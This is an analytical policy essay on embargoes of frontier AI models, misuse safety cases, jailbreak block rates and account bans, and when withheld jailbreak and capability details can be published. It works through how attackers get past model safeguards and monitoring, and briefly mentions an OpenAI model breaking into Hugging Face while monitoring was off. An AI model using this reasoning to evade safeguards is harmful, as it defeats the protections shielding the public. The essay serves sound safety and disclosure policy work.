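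The order also had no end date and applied "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). By contrast, CERT/CC requires an exact date for an embargo on a software flaw. A fixed date would have been a poor way to end this suspension if the bypass was as dangerous as officials believed, but they could have published a test for Anthropic to pass. Sacks' remark about patching the jailbreak came closest to such a test, though it didn't specify how often the patch had to work.

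Four members of the House asked for such a test on 18 June. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked Lutnick for his evidence. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem before the order, and which criteria he would use to rescind the order. These are good questions to ask about any embargo on a model, because a developer can't work toward a remedy that nobody has defined.

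At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, said the order had been "based on our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said CAISI was responsible for such assessments, as S&P Global (2026) reports. He also said other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and hadn't needed to. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement.

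Kessler expected the government to write more rules for releasing advanced models. Meanwhile, he said, companies knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the officially voluntary process in the June executive order. The suspension gives developers a strong reason to tell the government quickly when they receive a report like Amazon's, but there is still no published standard for how good a fix must be.

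## Testing whether safeguards reduce the risk enough

The safety case could be a starting point for writing the standard that was missing from the Fable 5 dispute. Operators in fields such as aviation and nuclear power use safety cases to show that a dangerous system is safe enough to run. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment.

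The paper, by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't do the dangerous thing. In a control case, the developer accepts that it can and argues that mitigations keep the risk tolerably low. A developer that had removed a capability could make an inability case, but one that has only blocked or restricted it needs a control case, which is harder to make because it depends on what attackers will do as well as on what the model can do.

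### A misuse case, step by step

The UK's AISI set out a plan for control cases in *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, describes them, gathers evidence before and after release, and argues that the evidence is sufficient. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) applied this plan to an imaginary developer whose model would be dangerous without safeguards.

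The case covers only a novice attacker who works alone, has little or no experience in the field and has less than $30,000. This narrows it a great deal, since it excludes trained teams and governments. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The developer must also argue that helping novices along one particular path is the only way the model could push the risk above the limit.

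The next step is to estimate the harm without safeguards. Experts judge how many people make an attempt each year, how long they keep trying, how likely they are to succeed without the model, and how much damage a successful attempt would do. Tests of the model without safeguards then show how much it would improve these people's chances of success.

To measure how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, the developer gives testers a representative set of harmful requests and records how many they get answered as they spend more hours trying. Each answer receives a grade between 0 (no help) and 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model). The testers should be more skilled than the average novice attacker and have at least the same resources. They should also earn large sums for succeeding and own no shares in the company, so that they have no incentive to hold back.

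Account bans need a separate test, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer leaves the accounts open, tells testers when it would have banned them, and adds a time penalty to their score. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. Experts then adjust that figure for illegal methods the team can't use.

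An "uplift model" combines these estimates:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

uplift = expected harm with the guarded model − expected harm with no model

Safeguards affect the result by using up the attacker's time. Suppose some work would take x weeks with the unguarded model, and getting past the safeguards adds E weeks. The attacker's chance of success after x + E weeks with the guarded model is then the same as after x weeks with the unguarded one:

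p_guarded(x + E) = p_unguarded(x)

Here is an example with invented numbers. Ten people a year make an attempt, and each spends 12 weeks on it. Each week of work adds 0.05 percentage points to a person's chance of success without AI, and 0.5 points with the unguarded model. With safeguards in place, each person spends three weeks evading them for every week of useful work, so only three of the 12 weeks are useful.

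| Situation | Useful weeks | Chance per attempt | Successes per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 12 | 0.6% | 0.06 | – |
| Unguarded model | 12 | 6.0% | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Guarded model | 3 | 1.5% | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Guarded model, evasion takes half as long | 4.8 | 2.4% | 0.24 | 0.18 |

If the developer accepts up to 0.1 additional successful attacks a year, the guarded model passes. It fails once somebody finds a jailbreak that halves the evasion time. It also fails, with the same uplift of 0.18, if 20 people a year make an attempt instead of ten, and red-teaming cannot measure how many people will try. Clymer and colleagues call their version a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and advise caution wherever the conclusion depends heavily on its details. The main benefit of such a risk model may be that developers have to write down the guesses behind a release, so that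 others can dispute them.

### When the case lapses

Safeguards that passed testing before release may fail afterwards, because many more people are trying to get around them. The imaginary developer therefore keeps testing after release. If the estimated risk is rising toward the limit, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

Clymer and colleagues chose the month arbitrarily, but they show how to check whether such a period is short enough. In their simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards. The risk takes three months to pass the limit, because novices need a long time to finish an attempt, so a response within one month would come early enough. However, the simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't prompt more people to try, which seems optimistic if the jailbreak makes the news.

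The case no longer holds if any of the following happens:

- The forecast risk passes the limit and the developer doesn't correct it in time.
- The developer weakens the safeguards or stops testing them.
- The likely attackers turn out to be more capable than the novices in the case.
- The model becomes able to raise the risk by some other path.
- Attackers can cause the harm faster than the developer can respond.

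Hacking can easily meet the last condition. Making a pathogen takes a novice months and many questions, while an attacker with one working exploit may need only an afternoon. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make when a few requests can cause serious harm, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open problem. Their method therefore works better for biological weapons than for the hacking skills that got Fable 5 suspended.

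### What a 99% block rate means

Developers usually publish a much simpler figure, the share of attacks that a filter stops. If a filter stops 99% of attempts, like the one in the Fable 5 example, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 39.5% for 50 attempts (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) and 63.4% for 100.

Bans seem to improve matters greatly. Suppose that half of all blocked attempts also cost the attacker the account. Each attempt then has a 1% chance of succeeding, a 49.5% chance of ending in a ban, and a 49.5% chance of leaving the attacker where they started. If s is the chance that an account ever succeeds,

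s = 0.01 + 0.495 × s

so s = 0.01 / 0.505, or about 2%. But somebody with 20 accounts has a chance of 1 − (1 − 0.0198)²⁰, which is about 33%.

The ban makes so little difference to this attacker because an account lasts for about two attempts on average, so 20 accounts allow about 40 attempts, which would have a 33% chance of success even without a ban. The ban does slow the attacker down. Opening 20 accounts takes less than three and a half hours at ten minutes each, but nearly three weeks if an identity check makes each one take a full day. A developer that reports how quickly it bans people should therefore also report how long banned users need to open a new account.

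All of these figures depend on the assumption of independence, which is probably wrong for most real attackers. Suppose instead that testers try 100 methods, and that the filter always stops 99 of them and never stops the other one. Its block rate is still 99%, but an attacker's chances now depend on what the attacker does:

| Filter and attacker | 1 attempt | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
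| Filter fails at random | 1% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
| One method always works; attacker repeats a single random method | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| One method always works; attacker tries a new method each time | 1% | 50% | 100% |
| One method always works; attacker already knows which | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A calculation that assumes attempts are independent exaggerates the danger from an attacker who repeats a blocked request, because repeating it gains nothing. An attacker who learns from each failure, or reads about someone else's success, does much better than the calculation suggests. Accounts aren't independent either, since the developer may recognise a shared payment card and close several at once, and the attacker can apply what they learned on one account to the next.

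The difference is even larger for someone who needs many answers. An attacker who needed 30 answers would have to make about 3,000 attempts and would lose nearly 1,500 accounts if the filter failed at random. If another filter had the same published block rate but was vulnerable to a universal jailbreak, the attacker would only have to find the jailbreak once and could then ask all 30 questions.

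For this reason, the number of hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, which AISI measures, is a better measure of ASL-3-style safeguards than a block rate. A block rate is still useful for comparing two versions of a filter on the same attacks. To judge the risk, a reader also needs to know which methods the testers used and how helpful the model's answers were when an attack succeeded.

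### OpenAI's standard

Even a perfect measurement wouldn't determine how much risk is acceptable, and so far developers have mostly decided that for themselves. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" before the company releases a model with a High level of dangerous capability. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

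Under the process described in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of the company's leaders, reviews a report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. It assesses the remaining risk and recommends whether to release the model. The company's top leadership makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not require removing a dangerous capability, stating that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability." OpenAI can instead argue that malicious users can't get the dangerous help, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. These arguments are reasonable, but the framework doesn't specify how strong the evidence for them has to be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, says it is "very unclear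 what level of assurance would suffice" for misuse safeguards.

The rules were even less complete for Critical capability, the highest level. The 2025 version of the framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a model at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still rated Astra under the existing version.

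### Anthropic's standard

Anthropic's early policies made a firmer promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate mitigations in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0 (February 2026) separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) now recommends a stricter standard for the industry than Anthropic promises to meet itself. For any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, it recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using the product or stealing the model's weights. Anthropic promises to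 keep its own safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3. It expects to meet the recommended standard too but says it can't guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting.

The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. The policy sets four capability thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that might sabotage important work, and one for automated research. None specifically covers hacking, although hacking was the reason for the restrictions on Mythos Preview.

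*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the rewrite, responds to expected complaints about the move away from "hard commitments" by saying that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors didn't make similar ones. That is a fair point about the wording, but the original promise was useful mainly because it told outsiders what Anthropic would do when stopping was expensive. An April 2026 version of the policy states more clearly that Anthropic is free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate, but any company already has that freedom.

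Another April revision did more to strengthen outside scrutiny by allowing the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an external review of the company's Risk Reports and requiring the trust to approve the reviewers. Without such a request, the policy requires an external review only when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. A report on a model with dangerous knowledge of biology may therefore never receive an external review.

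### The European code

Signing the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers that sign can use it to show regulators that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most advanced models, signatories must set criteria in advance for deciding whether the risks are acceptable, and include a safety margin. They may go ahead only if the risks meet those criteria. Otherwise they must take further measures, which can include restricting or withdrawing the model.

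Under the code, developers write and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk instead of following a single level set for everybody. They could choose a lenient standard, but the EU's AI Office can question it.

A developer may also have two overlapping sets of rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under the AI Act, explains that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on the legal thresholds for computing power. OpenAI should therefore name the framework it is using when it calls a risk acceptable.

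| Rules | What the developer must show | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its safety group |
| Anthropic | Safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3; the "strong argument" is a recommendation | Chief executive and the policy's responsible officer |
| EU code | Risks meet criteria the developer set in advance | The developer, subject to the AI Office |

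None of these rules sets a numerical limit like the 0.1 attacks a year in the example above. That is understandable, because nobody can estimate the risk that precisely, and a false number might be worse than none. But without a number, two honest people can read the same test results and disagree about whether the model passed.

### Comparing the risk with other models

Developers also disagree about what to measure the risk against. A developer can estimate how dangerous the world is with its model in it, or it can estimate the marginal risk, which is how much danger the model adds to a world that already contains its competitors' models.

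A good argument for using marginal risk is that if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, withholding one model protects almost nobody and takes a useful tool away from everyone else. Anthropic relied on this argument when it pointed out that weaker models could find the flaws in Amazon's report. In its policy, Anthropic also argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

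But every developer can make the same argument. Suppose five companies offer equally dangerous models, and an attacker needs only one of them. Together the models cause an additional 0.5 successful attacks a year. If any one company withdrew its model, attackers would switch to another and the number of attacks wouldn't change. Each company can therefore truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, and adding up the five reports would miss the attacks that the models cause together.

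The comparison also allows standards to slip gradually, as DeepSeek's rule for publishing weights might. Anthropic and OpenAI prevent this by using fixed baselines when they decide whether a capability is dangerous. Anthropic uses 2023, and OpenAI uses 2021 for novice weapon makers. But both allow themselves to consider what competitors are doing when they decide whether to go ahead anyway.

OpenAI allows itself to weaken its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released an equally dangerous system without comparable protection. It must also find that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. If two companies followed this rule, neither could let its safeguards become weaker than the other's, but both could gradually weaken them towards the level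 of a third company that ignored the rule.

Anthropic puts more weight on procedure. If marginal risk is a major factor in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. The company must also compare its models with competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. It also promises to say when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the marginal risk is small.

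That last promise is the most useful part of either policy for the public, because it helps prevent people from mistaking a small marginal risk for a small absolute risk. Developers should publish both estimates. Governments can use the absolute estimate to judge how much protection people need, and the marginal estimate to judge how much restricting a single model would help.

A fair comparison also has to count only what attackers can get other models to do, because a model doesn't help them much if they can't get past its safeguards. FAR.AI found a universal attack on Grok 4.5 that took few resources and found none on Fable 5, so two models with similar capabilities could add very different amounts to the baseline. Anthropic's test of Amazon's bypass was more relevant than a comparison of general ability because it gave other models the same tasks.

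### What testers miss

Even if all of this is right, determined attackers will probably find something the testers missed, as the formula for the block rate shows. Suppose each skilled person who spends a month on a model has a 1% chance of finding a universal jailbreak. A company that hires 50 such people has a 39.5% chance that at least one of them succeeds, so it will probably find nothing. If 1,000 equally skilled people try after the release, the chance is over 99.99%, because there are more of them.

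OpenAI's framework also treats any single test for dangerous capability as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model might do in use. Developers should be just as cautious in interpreting tests of their safeguards, which show at best how well the safeguards resisted the people who tried to bypass them.

One response is to bring in more outside testers, as when the US government's CAISI tested Fable 5. Outsiders bring different methods and have less reason to want a good result, but they can only test what the company lets them see. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to work inside the company as "embedded assessors". According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they receive material such as unfinished models, source code and training data.

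Safety researchers told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that this fell short of the "employee-like access" OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more people and that it expected to work more closely with them over time.

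The terms for publishing results are better. According to Apollo's announcement, quoted in thezvi's post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to leave out confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the omissions affect its conclusions.

These first assessments concern how models behave during training and inside the company, so they won't show whether a novice could get past the filters on the public product.

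A second response is monitoring, which may let a developer quickly notice a bypass it couldn't prevent. OpenAI's new monitoring for its most capable models checks every token and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Constantin reports that it adds about 20% to the computing required. Against hacking, an alert within half an hour would be much more useful than a correction within a month, provided somebody acts on it. But monitoring misses activity it can't identify as worrying, and a developer that underestimates a model's capabilities may not switch it on. The new monitoring wasn't running on the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face, because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

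The remaining response is to give every safety case an expiry date. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI says it has adopted safety cases for training as an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity. A chatbot's filters can also change in an afternoon and a new jailbreak can spread overnight, whereas an aircraft's design stays much the same between inspections. A safety case should therefore lapse on a fixed date, or earlier if the developer changes the model or its safeguards or if somebody reports a serious bypass.

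Anthropic's Risk Reports come close to this. The company publishes one every three to six months and adds an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. But a report may describe the situation as it was up to 30 days before publication, so the description could be about seven months old when the next report appears. Clymer and colleagues' method uses a one-month forecast, so a developer following it would have to renew its estimate several times in that period.

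## When withheld details can be published

Nobody can withdraw a document once strangers have copied it, whereas a developer can switch off a model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, or withdraw a safety case when somebody finds a new jailbreak. A report on a dangerous capability also usually mixes useful warnings with material that should never get out, so people who hold details under embargo have to decide fairly precisely what to publish.

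### Five kinds of detail

Suppose a tester gets a chatbot to write working instructions for making a dangerous virus. The tester's report might tell readers:

- that the model can do this at all
- how strong the capability is, for example how much it improves a novice's chances
- how the tester drew it out of the model, perhaps through extra training or by connecting it to other software
- how the tester got past the safeguards
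- the instructions themselves

Governments and hospitals can start preparing once they know that the capability exists and roughly how strong it is. Other evaluators need the tester's method to check the result, and other developers need the bypass to test their own models, but hardly anyone needs the instructions.

A measure that makes one withheld detail safe to publish can leave another just as dangerous. The wording of a jailbreak becomes much less useful to an attacker once the developer has retrained its classifier and outside testers have confirmed that the jailbreak no longer works. Instructions the model gave for making a virus remain as dangerous as before, because they work without the model, so no safeguard on the model can justify publishing them. An exploit the model wrote also works without it, but loses most of its value to an attacker once the vendor has patched the flaw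 and users have installed the patch.

Developers and testers can usually publish the strength of a capability or safeguard early. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* reports 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which lets customers compare the two models without learning how to attack either. Withholding this information can leave outsiders unsure how serious a problem is. Two weeks after the government's order against Fable 5, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, still described the severity of the bypass as contested. The NSA's encryption warning left similar uncertainty, and outsiders resorted to guessing.

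Whether to announce that a capability exists depends partly on who can use the model. In their 2024 proposal for a government clearinghouse, O'Brien and colleagues (a different team from the one behind *Deep Ignorance*) argue that while defenders prepare, attackers must be either unaware that the capability is available or unable to access a model that has it. Anthropic could announce Mythos Preview's hacking skills in April 2026 because it was withholding the model. A developer that has already published its weights can't restrict access, so it has more reason to warn defenders privately first. Defenders may not have long to prepare, since anyone with the weights can run the same tests.

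Researchers can publish a partial version of the method. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of weaknesses in language-model systems, makes public its scoring rules, summary results and prompts with the dangerous parts removed. It restricts the full transcripts to affected companies and to peer reviewers under confidentiality. The researchers can also provide a cryptographic commitment, similar to the hashes Anthropic published for its unpatched flaws. This lets a reviewer check that everyone received the same data, but ordinary readers still have to trust the reviewers.

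### Waiting for a verified measure

The most obvious time to publish is after somebody has verified a fix. This works fairly well for a jailbreak if somebody other than the developer tests the fix on the version people use. Otherwise the developer can choose an easy test, or define the problem so narrowly that blocking one phrase solves it.

A developer can also manipulate this condition by never declaring the problem solved. It may want to call the problem fixed early to end an embargo on the model, since that brings in revenue, but it may prefer to wait before ending an embargo on the details, since publication may embarrass it. Anthropic's reward programme forbids participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without the company's consent, so the company can wait as long as it likes.

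One company's fix doesn't protect another company's users, and *FLARE-AI* found little evidence that developers share flaw reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models might have the same flaw. A tester should therefore give other developers a chance to check their own models before publishing a jailbreak that one company has fixed. But if testers have to wait for every company to finish, any one company can block publication by doing nothing.

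If publication must wait until the capability is removed, the details may stay secret indefinitely, including those that would help defenders.

### Setting a date

A fixed date prevents a company from blocking publication by ignoring the report. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) describes flaws in systems that let AI agents buy things. The researchers notified three platforms on 6 July 2026 and said they would publish everything on 4 October, 90 days later, withholding the exact code locations and working exploits until then. When they released their preprint in July, Google's reward programme had declined their reports as belonging to a lower tier, and the other two platforms hadn't responded substantively.

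Without a set publication date, those two platforms could have kept the findings secret by not replying. But setting a date means the researchers might publish exploits for platforms that nobody has repaired. The finder has most of the power to manipulate the date, and might choose one that suits a conference at the expense of the people at risk. CERT/CC forbids repeated extensions because they would let the parties delay publication indefinitely.

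Ninety days is a reasonable guess at how long a software patch takes, but a retrained classifier can often block a jailbreak within days. No waiting period would be long enough to justify publishing the virus instructions.

### Log4Shell and the rising baseline

Secrecy also stops being useful once attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. In two versions of the example, a jailbroken model finds the flaw that month, when no other tool can, and the jailbreak counts as serious. In a third version, a model finds it today, when every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak gets the lowest rating. The model does the same thing in all three versions, and Anthropic explains that "the level changes because the baseline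 moved".

This works well for Log4Shell because anyone can run ordinary scanners on a vulnerable machine and see whether they report the flaw. Once the scanners report it, withholding the model's answer no longer protects anyone.

Models' general skill at finding flaws is much harder to compare, because the flaws that matter most are the ones nobody knows about. Suppose a withheld model finds 100 flaws in a set of programs and the best public model finds 95 of them. The five it misses could include one that lets an attacker into hospital systems. A test on famous old flaws might not detect this difference, especially if both models were trained on text about those flaws. A result like the one for Log4Shell can therefore justify publishing what a model found, but it is little evidence of what the model could find next.

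Whoever picks the comparison can manipulate the baseline. A developer could compare its model with unusually strong rivals, give those rivals more attempts, or ignore their safeguards. It could also raise the baseline by releasing another model. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, called the choice of baseline an open question. If every developer withholds its strongest models, the public baseline may not rise for a long time, and the details would stay secret even where defenders could use them.

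Open-source maintainers have been debating a practical version of this. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a thread on a security mailing list, Stanley (2026) wrote that his projects already limited embargoes to 90 days but their processes were "bursting at the seams" because of the volume of reports. A member of Red Hat's cryptography team said that separate groups using language models were reporting the same flaws while the first report was still under embargo. Bachmeyer (2026) concluded that maintainers should treat any flaw found with a public model as already public, and fix it in the open if that is faster. Another participant replied that public reports put maintainers under pressure and help attackers.

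Both concerns fit into a rough calculation. Let q be the danger from attackers who find the flaw on their own, as a fraction of the danger if everyone knew about it. Working in public is safer when

days to patch in public < q × days to patch in private

If a flaw takes 15 days to patch in public and 60 in private, working in public is safer when the chance that attackers already know about the flaw is above 25%. Duplicate reports suggest that this chance is high. The same reasoning could apply to a jailbreak that several people discover in the same week, because the developer can fix it with a new classifier. It doesn't justify publishing a method for drawing out a capability that nobody can remove, because publication wouldn't bring a fix any closer.

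### After a leak or an attack

If a detail has already leaked, or attackers are using it, an embargo mainly keeps it from defenders. Almost anyone can leak it, including a rival company or a finder who is tired of waiting. The developer may also keep withholding a detail without knowing that attackers have it, because a criminal with a working jailbreak has every reason to keep quiet about it.

*FLARE-AI* surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that only CERT/CC and Google asked reporters whether they had gone public or soon would. But the people who handle reports called this information critical for deciding what to do first.

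A leak should end the embargo only for the details that leaked. If a jailbreak appears on social media, the developer can acknowledge it and tell customers what to do, but has no reason to publish the answers the jailbreak produced. For weapons, even confirming a leak can do harm. If an obscure website lists ten recipes for a toxin and only one works, an expert who publicly confirms that one saves an attacker the work of finding it.

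### What the proposals say about closing a report

O'Brien and colleagues want defenders to have as much time as possible before a capability becomes public, but they give no rule for when that period should end. They note that people who report such a capability face no deadline, and they recommend setting one for developers, citing a US law that gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a cyber incident. That deadline would determine when the government learns of a capability, but the public could still wait indefinitely.

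Their two imaginary cases suggest why one rule would be difficult. In the hacking case, agencies use the model to find and patch flaws in critical infrastructure. When an adversary builds a similar model a year later, its attacks have little effect, so the report could reasonably be closed. In the biology case, a design tool produces plausible new viruses, and the agencies improve DNA screening, work on vaccines and keep monitoring, with no obvious point at which the case would end.

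Under the proposal, developers would also leave fine-tuning techniques out of their reports, because competitors or thieves might want them. This makes commercial sense, but if the tester used fine-tuning to draw out the capability, officials would struggle to reproduce the result.

*FLARE-AI* builds on a 2025 paper on third-party flaw reporting by Longpre and colleagues and adopts its very broad definition of a flaw. The definition includes behaviour that breaks an unwritten safety policy, so a tester could arguably report a dangerous capability without pointing to any bug. The tool can send one report to many developers and coordinators at once. *FLARE-AI* doesn't set a date for secrecy to end, and leaves policymakers to balance researchers' incentives against preventing harm. Because the tool stores nothing centrally, the reporter decides who receives a copy, and no central body decides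 when the secrecy ends.

The newest proposal, the Frontier Model Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework, could help with that decision. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it scores a jailbreak from zero to three on much the same four axes as Anthropic's draft and also uses a moving baseline. The Forum stresses that a zero doesn't mean a jailbreak is harmless. It is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

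Assessors who use these ratings to decide on publication should rate a jailbreak as if it were already public, because Anthropic's draft gives a secret jailbreak a lower score for discoverability than a public one. SecurityBrief UK describes one example that gets the highest rating, a publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many hacking tasks. The same prompt could score lower if only one trusted researcher knew it, and might then look mild enough to publish.

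### Removal or any mitigation

Waiting for removal would keep many findings secret forever, while accepting any mitigation would let the developer end an embargo whenever it likes.

A defender of the strict rule could answer that permanent secrecy is sometimes right. People who run flawed software need details of the flaw to protect themselves, but nobody needs a virus recipe for protection against the virus, and publishing one could do enormous, irreversible harm. This argument is convincing for keeping the recipe secret, but much less so for withholding the fact that a model can write one, which governments need to know, or a jailbreak that no longer works.

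The best argument for letting developers decide when to publish withheld details is that they know their systems and that outside control could make them secretive. After the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, Timothy Laseter, a business professor at the University of Virginia, warned that companies might hide problems if reporting them automatically led to punishment or a shutdown. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026) reports his warning and the view of his colleague Chris Parker, who compares the problem to product recalls, where a company may know of a defect that neither customers nor regulators can see. Laseter's warning is a good reason not to punish companies for reporting, but it doesn't show that they should also decide how long everyone else stays uninformed. Parker's comparison suggests that someone outside the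 company should check that decision.

### Staged release with review dates

A compromise is to release the details in stages and set a date for reviewing whatever remains secret. The periods below are illustrative, and most come from software practice.

| Detail | Who gets it first | When the public gets it |
|---|---|---|
| That the capability exists, and roughly how strong it is | Defenders and a coordinator, within days | At the model's release or after 30 days, whichever is sooner |
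| How testers drew it out | Other evaluators, in confidence | Review after 90 days |
| How they passed the safeguards | The developer, then other affected developers | After 90 days if outsiders confirm the fixes; otherwise another review |
| An exploit | The software's maker | 30 days after the patch |
| Instructions for a weapon | As few people as possible | Never; yearly review of who holds copies |

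At a review, anyone who wants to keep details secret for longer would have to give an independent coordinator a reason, and the coordinator would publicly announce any extension it granted. The developer would not control the decision, and nobody would have to publish something dangerous on a fixed date. However, attackers could infer from an announcement that a jailbreak probably still works somewhere. The coordinator could reduce this problem by announcing extensions in batches, without naming the models.

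The reviews would take a lot of work. O'Brien and colleagues budgeted for a coordinating office of 15 people handling between 100 and 1,000 reports a year. If 1,000 reports each needed a review every 90 days, the office would have about 4,000 reviews a year, or roughly 270 per employee, on top of the new reports. It would have to reserve full reviews for the most serious findings and publish the withheld details of the rest by default.

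## Describing the capability that remains

When an embargoed finding comes out in stages, the public first learns that the capability exists and roughly how strong it is. The developer normally writes that description itself, in a system card published on the day of release. Its safeguards are already running by then, and small differences in wording can give readers very different ideas of the same model.

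### The phrases developers use

In May 2025 Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined whether" Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections, which people usually shorten to saying it could not rule this out. The phrase describes the state of the testing and gives no estimate of how likely the model is to have the capability, so a company could use it whether it thought the chance was 5% or 95%. Readers learned more from the system card's trial of how much Opus 4 improved people's weapons plans.

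OpenAI was more direct about GPT-6 Astra. Its *Safety overview*, published on 3 September 2026, says that Astra "meets our Critical threshold". According to the overview, Astra needs suitable tools and access, but it can then discover unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. A hospital's security team can plan around this description, but it applies to the underlying model, and the version sold to the public refuses advanced hacking requests.

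Anthropic described what Fable 5 can do as a product, with its safeguards in place. After calling Mythos 5 more effective at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model, Anthropic wrote on 30 June 2026 that Fable 5 "provides no such unique offensive capabilities". The two products have the same weights, so this is true only of what users can get through the safeguards, and only while the safeguards hold. Anthropic gave the safeguards as the reason, but someone who saw the sentence quoted alone could easily conclude that Fable 5 was a weaker model. At launch, Anthropic had reasoned that Fable 5's alignment would be similar to Mythos 5's because they share weights, and the same reasoning applies to Fable 5's underlying hacking skill.

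The word "unique" also hides a good deal. Blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, whose hacking capabilities CyberScoop called "impressive – though not unique". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes results for both underlying models:

| Test | Mythos 5, safeguards off | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that produced a working Firefox exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| Average milestones reached towards exploiting Chrome's code engine, out of 16 | 10.75 | 5.56 |
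| Known flaws reproduced from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |

The gap is enormous for Firefox exploits and small for reproducing known flaws. To know what the public can do with Fable 5, a reader needs the last column, and "no unique capabilities" gives no hint of it. (Opus 4.8 has safeguards of its own, so the public may get somewhat less than the table suggests.)

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it did not reach CB-2. It came to the same conclusions about Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

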